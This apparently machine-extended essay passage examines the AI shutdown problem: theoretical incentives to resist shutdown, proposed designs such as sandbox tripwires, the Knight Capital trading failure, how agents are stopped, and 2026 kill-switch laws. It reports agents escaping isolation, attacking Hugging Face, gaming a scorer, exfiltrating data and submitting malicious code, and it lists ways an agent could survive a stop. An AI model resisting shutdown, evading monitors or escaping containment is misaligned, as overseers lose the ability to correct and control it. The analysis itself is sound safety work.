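In the first, a machine can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Its preferences are consistent, it plans by predicting its own later choices, and it cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Under these and a few similar conditions, the machine will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what will happen after one.

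A machine will leave its shutdown button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed, and a useful machine will often have one. Suppose a robot is exactly indifferent between shutting down now and making five more deliveries. If it prefers six deliveries to five, and its preferences rank every pair of outcomes, it must also prefer six deliveries to shutting down, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

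In an earlier abstract for *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley adds that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the shutdown button. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step for as long as it runs. If it values each step at 90% of the one before, running forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. At 99%, running forever is worth 100 points, so the machine would give up ten times as much to prevent a shutdown that is otherwise certain. Yet people want a machine that manages long projects to be patient.

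Thorstad objects to the condition that the machine doesn't care about tampering. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. A machine could likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once someone has asked it to. The request is also evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game. Thornley answers that it would be difficult to train a machine to dislike manipulating the button. The theorem cannot settle this disagreement about what training produces, because it takes the machine's attitude to tampering as given.

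Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) tried to reason about training directly, assuming that a machine is equally likely to acquire any objective that would have produced the best behaviour in training. In a new situation, the machine can either shut down or move to other states that it can keep returning to. Take any objective that favours shutdown, and swap the score it gives shutdown with the score it gives one of these other states. If the machine is patient enough, the resulting objective favours that other state. Each such state allows a different swap, so when there are many of them, only a small minority of objectives favour shutdown.

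The calculation depends on the assumption of equal likelihood, which Thorstad rejects. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never saw one in training. He is right that trained models carry over much of what they learn, but they can carry over the wrong thing, as did the agent that learned to reach the end of a level instead of the coin. A model's experience of many different shutdown requests during training would be better evidence than either argument.

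One design that follows from Thornley's work drops the assumption that a machine can rank every pair of outcomes. The machine prefers one future to another only if both last equally long. It can then prefer six deliveries to five in the same time without preferring either to an earlier shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid worlds to behave approximately this way. The agents chose roughly at random how long the game would last and collected coins efficiently in the time they had.

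Thorstad points out that an agent of this kind can pass up large rewards. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. The agent would press the button about half the time, even if the longer game offered a thousand extra coins. This indifference is a serious defect in a robot that only needs to recharge its battery, but it is the purpose of the design for a machine that might extend its life by deceiving its operators.

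### Giving the stop command absolute priority

In their paper on preferences, Benavoli and colleagues show why no finite penalty for disobedience always outweighs what a machine could gain by disobeying. Suppose a machine earns up to 10 points per task and loses 100 for ignoring a stop command. If ignoring the command lets it finish 11 more tasks at 10 points each, it still gains 10 points overall. A larger penalty only raises the number of tasks required. An infinite penalty fails too, because adding 5 or 10 to infinity gives the same total, so the scores no longer distinguish a good way of doing a task from a bad one.

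They therefore use two scores, one for obeying the command and one for the task. The machine compares the first scores and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. With this *lexicographic* ordering, no number of completed tasks can make up for disobeying. The machine can still do useful work, because all options that obey the command tie on the first score.

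To obey, a machine must shut down when told to and stay on otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues warn that a machine could learn the wrong rule from examples that don't record whether anyone gave the command. If people preferred shutdown in most of those examples, the machine would learn to prefer shutdown in general. The researchers suggest building in the priority of obedience and letting the machine learn only the task, but they leave how to do this to future work.

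In their proof, the machine knows whether someone has given the command and can choose with certainty whether to comply. A real machine might be able to make compliance with some future command slightly more likely, perhaps by checking its microphone again. If it ranks options by their chance of compliance, even a one-in-a-million improvement outranks every task, so it might never stop checking. Benavoli and colleagues recognise a similar difficulty with an absolute rule against killing, which could forbid a robot to drive at all. They think a stop command is easier to handle because its meaning and consequences are clearer. But stopping requires a safe state. In their example, people can switch off an autopilot because a qualified pilot is there to take over.

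### A machine whose main goal is to be off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) explores the opposite approach, which others had already proposed. The machine's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to do useful work if it can't achieve the first. This drops Thornley's requirement that a machine not try to cause its own shutdown.

The machine runs inside two *sandboxes*, environments that restrict what a program can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, and breaking out of it gives access to an off button. The outer one is as strong as possible. The designers set up the inner sandbox so that any dangerous ability is enough to break out of it. For example, if they worry about a machine gaining unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the machine down when it visits. A weak machine can't reach the page and keeps working,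 while a stronger one visits it and shuts down.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who use this method will never create a dangerous machine. It has four assumptions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set is enough to open the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test a machine between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That machine will immediately break out and press the button.
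- The developers will then stop building stronger machines.

The conclusion follows easily from these assumptions, and Conitzer presents them mainly to show how much has to go right. A sudden jump in ability would make the second assumption false. Commercial pressure could make the fourth false, since a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox. The machine might also choose a destructive way to shut itself down, or create other AI systems to keep it off. And if people come to depend on a machine that has worked for years, they could suffer badly when it finds the button and switches itself off.

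### What the designers still have to specify

These designs specify how a machine should treat a request to stop, instead of specifying everything people want. This is a smaller task, but the resulting specification is also incomplete.

| Design | What someone still has to get right |
|---|---|
| Uncertain objective | The range of things people might value, and how reliable their decisions are |
| Utility indifference | The exact compensation, and a separate reason to maintain the button |
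| Safe interruption | A suitable learning method, and limits on how often people interrupt |
| No preference about duration | When one run of the machine ends and another begins |
| Absolute priority | Who may give the command, and what counts as obeying it |
| Shutdown as the main goal | Every dangerous ability, and which ways of shutting down are acceptable |

Even "off" needs a definition, because an agent could stop when its owner asks but leave a second program running to finish its work. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt therefore count a system as shut down only if any *subagents*, meaning other agents working for it, have stopped too. But if the definition covers every program the agent ever started, a stop command might also close down a hospital's booking system that the agent installed a year earlier. The designer has to decide which programs belong to the agent.

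Still, engineers are more likely to succeed in specifying how to stop an agent than in specifying everything it should do. A shop owner, for example, can probably list the accounts and computers an agent uses. Carey and Everitt's model also allows for a command that shuts the system down directly, whatever the system decides. The system then needs no incentive to obey, provided it can't interfere with the shutdown beforehand.

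## How trading systems and AI agents are stopped

Software can be hard to stop even when it has no objective to protect and cannot plan. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made trades no customer had asked for. It kept trading for 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the failure in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

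### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares they wanted. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

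In July 2012 Knight installed a new feature to replace Power Peg. It reused Power Peg's *flag*, a marker on an order that determines which code handles it. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

On 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started the old code, which no longer had a counter to stop it. The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

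From about 8 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". These were an early sign of trouble, but they were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. That account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not show the account's limit.

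The technology team looked for the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Teams commonly respond to a bad update by returning to the previous version, because it usually worked. The old code here had been harmless only as long as no order carried the flag. That environment assumption was now false, so Power Peg started on those seven servers too.

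Knight's staff could have disconnected the program from the market without diagnosing the fault. This would have delayed some genuine orders and left Knight with what it had already bought, but the position would have stopped growing. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Machine-safety standards are meant to spare people that decision in an emergency, but Knight's staff had to make it with millions of dollars at stake either way.

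### Limits that act before an order leaves

The SEC had adopted a rule on such risks in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block any order that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that have an implausible price or size or appear to be duplicates. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

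Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. After 45 minutes, the positions came to about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Enforcing a limit that low might often have interrupted normal trading, but the account would have reached even a $200 million limit in about 80 seconds.

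The SEC also suggested comparing the orders that left the program with those that entered it, much as a residual-current device compares currents to detect a shock. This check would have caught the fault even if nobody knew about Power Peg, because 212 incoming orders should not produce millions of outgoing ones.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to add such a control. In October 2011, staff accidentally left test data in a system that quotes share prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, the first time it had enforced the rule.

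European rules on stopping trading systems go further. Since 2018, an EU regulation known as RTS 6 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It cannot undo trades that have already taken place.

### The parts of an agent

Knight's program ran on eight servers that the firm owned, but an AI agent may depend on computers belonging to several companies. The model may run in its developer's data centre, while the program that turns its output into actions runs on the customer's machines and uses the customer's passwords to log in to a bank or an email service. Stopping the agent may require action on all of these systems.

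| Part | How someone can stop it | What may continue otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its host refuses further requests | The agent's program may switch to another model |
| The program that carries out the model's output | The operator ends it on every machine | Copies elsewhere, and tasks it has already scheduled |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | The services that accept them cancel them | Any program with a copy can still act |
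| Network access | The operator blocks its connections | The program can send commands to other machines |
| Actions already sent | The recipient cancels or reverses them | The payment, message or deletion takes effect |

Companies often use software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly, since most unexpected stops are faults. This software may also restart an agent that somebody has deliberately ended. It may therefore be better to cancel the agent's credentials and block its network access first, so that any surviving copy can do little, and then search for the copies.

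Cutting everything off at once can also do harm. An agent that is moving customer records to a new database may have deleted the old copy of a record before it finished writing the new one. Like a chemical plant, it may need to complete or undo certain steps before it stops. The designer has to decide which steps those are and plan for a fault that prevents the agent from finishing them.

Credentials that expire quickly can work like a dead man's switch. Suppose an access key lasts ten minutes and a separate monitoring system renews it only while everything looks normal. If the monitor fails or loses contact, the agent loses access within ten minutes. But an agent that takes two actions per second could take 1,200 more in that time. A one-minute key would cut this to 120, but any brief monitor failure would then interrupt useful work.

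The stop controls in ordinary agent software do not always work. In July 2026, researchers tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents and found that none reliably prevented actions from taking effect after a run was paused or cancelled, or timed out.

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice for organisations that build or run agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim and says formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC recommends human oversight, tightly controlled access and a sandbox. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. They should also make it easy for outsiders to identify whose agent is contacting their systems, which would help a victim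 find the only people able to stop it.

According to the news site DIGIT, the NCSC also advises organisations to write down what an agent may do, what it must not do, and when it should stop and ask for approval. The NCSC warns that an agent may interpret its goals "in literal or unexpected ways". Written limits are sensible, but they can be as incomplete as any other specification, so organisations still need to be able to halt the agent.

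### A payment that has already gone

Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's bills instructs the bank to send £20,000 to the wrong supplier. Five seconds later, the owner notices, shuts down the agent and cancels its access to the account. The bank already has a valid instruction and can carry it out without the agent. In Britain, an instant transfer usually arrives within seconds, and the payer generally cannot cancel it once the bank has received the instruction. Shutting down the agent prevents it from making more mistaken payments, but the owner can only try to recover the £20,000.

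Restarting the agent could cause another loss. If the owner ended the program after it sent a payment but before it recorded it, the restarted agent might find the bill still marked as unpaid and pay it again. The company can prevent this by attaching a unique reference to each payment, as long as the bank or the payment software rejects a second payment with the same reference.

The company could also give itself time to intervene by having the agent schedule every payment above £1,000 two working days ahead. A British payer can normally cancel a scheduled payment until the end of the working day before it is due, so someone would have at least a full working day to notice a mistake. Suppliers would wait slightly longer for their money, but the delay is worthwhile because a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. For smaller bills, a daily spending limit might be enough.

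Some outgoing actions have little effect until another person accepts them. On 28 July, monitoring at AISI detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related evaluations, but they found that the agent had already submitted a malicious change to a real public software project. The people who run such a project normally review proposed changes before accepting them, so they could still reject this one. If the agent could have changed the project directly, AISI's response would have come too late to prevent it.

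After that summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detection after the fact would not be enough on its own, and the AISI incident supports his view.

### Fable 5 and Hugging Face

Two cases from the summer of 2026 show that how a stop works can depend on who controls the system. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with added filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

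On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees. Perez recounts that the company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way to get past the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It trained a new filter that blocked the method, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

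This stop was technically easy because Anthropic controlled access to the systems both models ran on. It was also much broader than the order required, since Americans lost access too, including organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence. Anthropic could have cut off fewer users if it had been able to verify their nationality, but that would have meant collecting personal information from all of them.

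Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had no control over the agents that attacked it in July. The agents came from an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, run with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its test four days later.

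Early reports were mostly about the agents' theft of test answers. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), for example, reports OpenAI's statement that its models had accessed solutions stored in Hugging Face's database. A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which Perez cites, found that the agents seemed more focused on how the automatic scorer worked than on the answers. The attack is therefore an extreme case of a machine trying to score well in ways its designers never wanted.

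Hugging Face could act at once because it needed no one's permission to defend its own servers, and an intrusion clearly should be stopped. But it could remove the agents only from its own systems. If they had moved to another company's servers, that company would have had to detect and expel them too. Only OpenAI could shut the agents down at their source, and it first had to discover that they were its own.

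With Fable 5, everyone knew which system to stop and who could stop it. The dispute was about whether the evidence justified stopping it and whether the government had the authority to do so. A faster shutdown switch would not have settled that dispute. These cases therefore call for different remedies. Reliable labels on agents might have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker, but better rules about evidence would not have.

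### Incidents in which nobody stopped the system

Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He began with about 1,400 reported incidents of harm and had two language models from different companies classify each one independently, using a procedure he had fixed in advance. The analysis found no stop in about 970 of the 1,213 incidents he retained, or roughly 80%.

Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the models also classified what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, such as somebody with the authority to order a stop. For physical harms and for AI agents, it was mostly the technical ability to stop the system. If this is right, a law that only let officials order shutdowns would do little about agents, because companies might be unable to comply.

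The 80% figure does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail. When someone stops a system before it does any harm, there may be no incident to report. Some harms are over in an instant, as when a program publishes a false statement about a person, so there may be nothing running to stop. Reports may also omit a stop that did happen, particularly if a company quietly switched off its own product.

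Using language models as coders introduces further errors. Two models may agree only because similar training leads them to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with different backgrounds. As a rough estimate, suppose the models missed 30% of the actual stops and reported no false ones. The 20% they found would then be 70% of the true share, which would be about 29%. That would still leave 71% without a stop, so errors of this size would not overturn the main result.

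The classification of what was missing is less reliable. To say that better technology would have stopped an agent, the person classifying the incident has to imagine how it would have gone with that technology. It may be unclear from a short news report whether staff lacked a switch, lacked permission to use it, or failed to notice the problem. Asking people who know the systems to classify a random sample of incidents would be a good test of this result.

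### The law in December 2026

Perez also surveyed forty instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how different organisations should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The duplicate payment shows why rules about preservation and restarting matter.

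Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, for example in hiring or policing, so an agent that runs a shop might not qualify. Article 14 also leaves designers to decide what a safe state is, which was the hardest part of stopping a walking robot. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028.

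In the US House of Representatives, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. Congress had enacted no rules on stopping AI by the time Perez completed his study in early October.

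Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a bill that would cover AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to refuse new requests, block users, reduce computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order the company to use these controls, but would have no switch of its own.

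Officials could issue an order if unintended behaviour by an AI caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. Several triggers require no damage, including sabotage of a shutdown command by the system, which some theories of machine incentives predict, and hiding its actions from monitors. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials might restrict access before ordering a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users where possible and confirm that it had complied.

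Such orders cannot replace automatic limits, because losses can reach the damage threshold too quickly. At its average rate, Knight lost $100 million in about ten minutes. An official would probably need longer than that to establish that an incident qualified and consult other departments.

Fines for disobeying an emergency order would reach $20 million per day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). That is almost fifteen times the daily revenue of a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year. The largest developers might therefore find it cheaper to pay the fines for a few days than to shut down a profitable system.

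California began its own review on 18 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that it did not itself require a kill switch. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) describes one proposal under review, which would have an independent organisation keep checking that each company's switch works.

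The resulting report recommends that developers of large AI systems show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials could order a shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Gillian Hadfield, one of the panel's four experts, co-wrote the 2019 paper that compared AI objectives to incomplete contracts. A power to intervene in unforeseen emergencies resembles the residual control in such contracts.

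UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the proposed conditions for a shutdown order. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, and then investigate what had happened. These provisions cover some of the issues that Perez found other laws had left open, but they are recommendations and need new state legislation to take effect.

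### Arguments over compulsory shutdown

Supporters of these laws point out that companies may have no legal duty to be able to stop the systems they build. According to Nairametrics, Lieu argues that this gap has become more dangerous as AI moves from answering questions to carrying out transactions and controlling transport. Moran presents the bill as a way to keep control of a technology he thinks should continue to advance.

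Knight Capital gives this argument some support. The firm had a strong financial reason to prepare for a runaway program, yet it did not connect its limits to its orders or tell staff when to disconnect. But a rule already required Knight to have better controls, so a legal duty was not enough. California's proposal that companies demonstrate their ability to stop a system is therefore better than only requiring them to have that ability. Showing that a switch works on one idle server proves little, so a useful demonstration would include stopping copies on many machines, cancelling credentials and dealing with work in progress.

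Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against problems like the July intrusion. He also warned that companies might treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. His first objection is a persuasive argument against relying on official orders in a fast-moving attack, but a weaker one against requiring companies to prepare their own controls, which they could use without waiting for an official. His second depends on whether companies now do more than a law would require, and the evidence from Knight gives some reason to doubt that they do.

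Stopping a model is harder when other services depend on it. If thousands of businesses use one model to answer customers, schedule deliveries or monitor equipment, a shutdown interrupts all of them. According to Anadolu Agency, developers might have to move these services to a backup or an earlier version. This may often work, but Knight made its losses worse by returning to an earlier version that no longer suited the systems around it. Companies would need to test the fallback under current conditions, and services such as hospitals would also need a way to operate without the model.

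Officials with the power to stop dangerous systems might use it to punish a company they dislike or to favour its competitors, and attackers might try to trigger it. The government may have had good reasons for the Fable 5 order that it did not publish, so the order does not prove misuse. But outsiders could not judge those reasons, and even a mistaken order would have left users without access for 19 days. Court review and published evidence would reduce these risks. Requiring a court's approval beforehand would reduce them further but cause delay, so California's proposal to act first and allow a challenge afterwards is a reasonable compromise when danger is imminent.

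None of these powers reaches a copy that the developer does not control. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download. Shutting down the developer's servers has no effect on a downloaded or stolen copy, because it runs on someone else's computers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, unauthorised access by an AI system to its own *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be grounds for an emergency order. But if the system had already sent its weights elsewhere, the order would come too late to contain it.

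Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a way to stop agents wherever someone could halt them, and emergency authority over the infrastructure they use. A cloud company could suspend the machines running an agent even if nobody knew who had built it. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, including fallbacks that do not depend on AI. The biggest data centres are practical places to intervene because large models need many expensive processors. A smaller model on a private computer could escape an order to suspend it, so banks, software projects and other possible targets would still have to be able to refuse its instructions.
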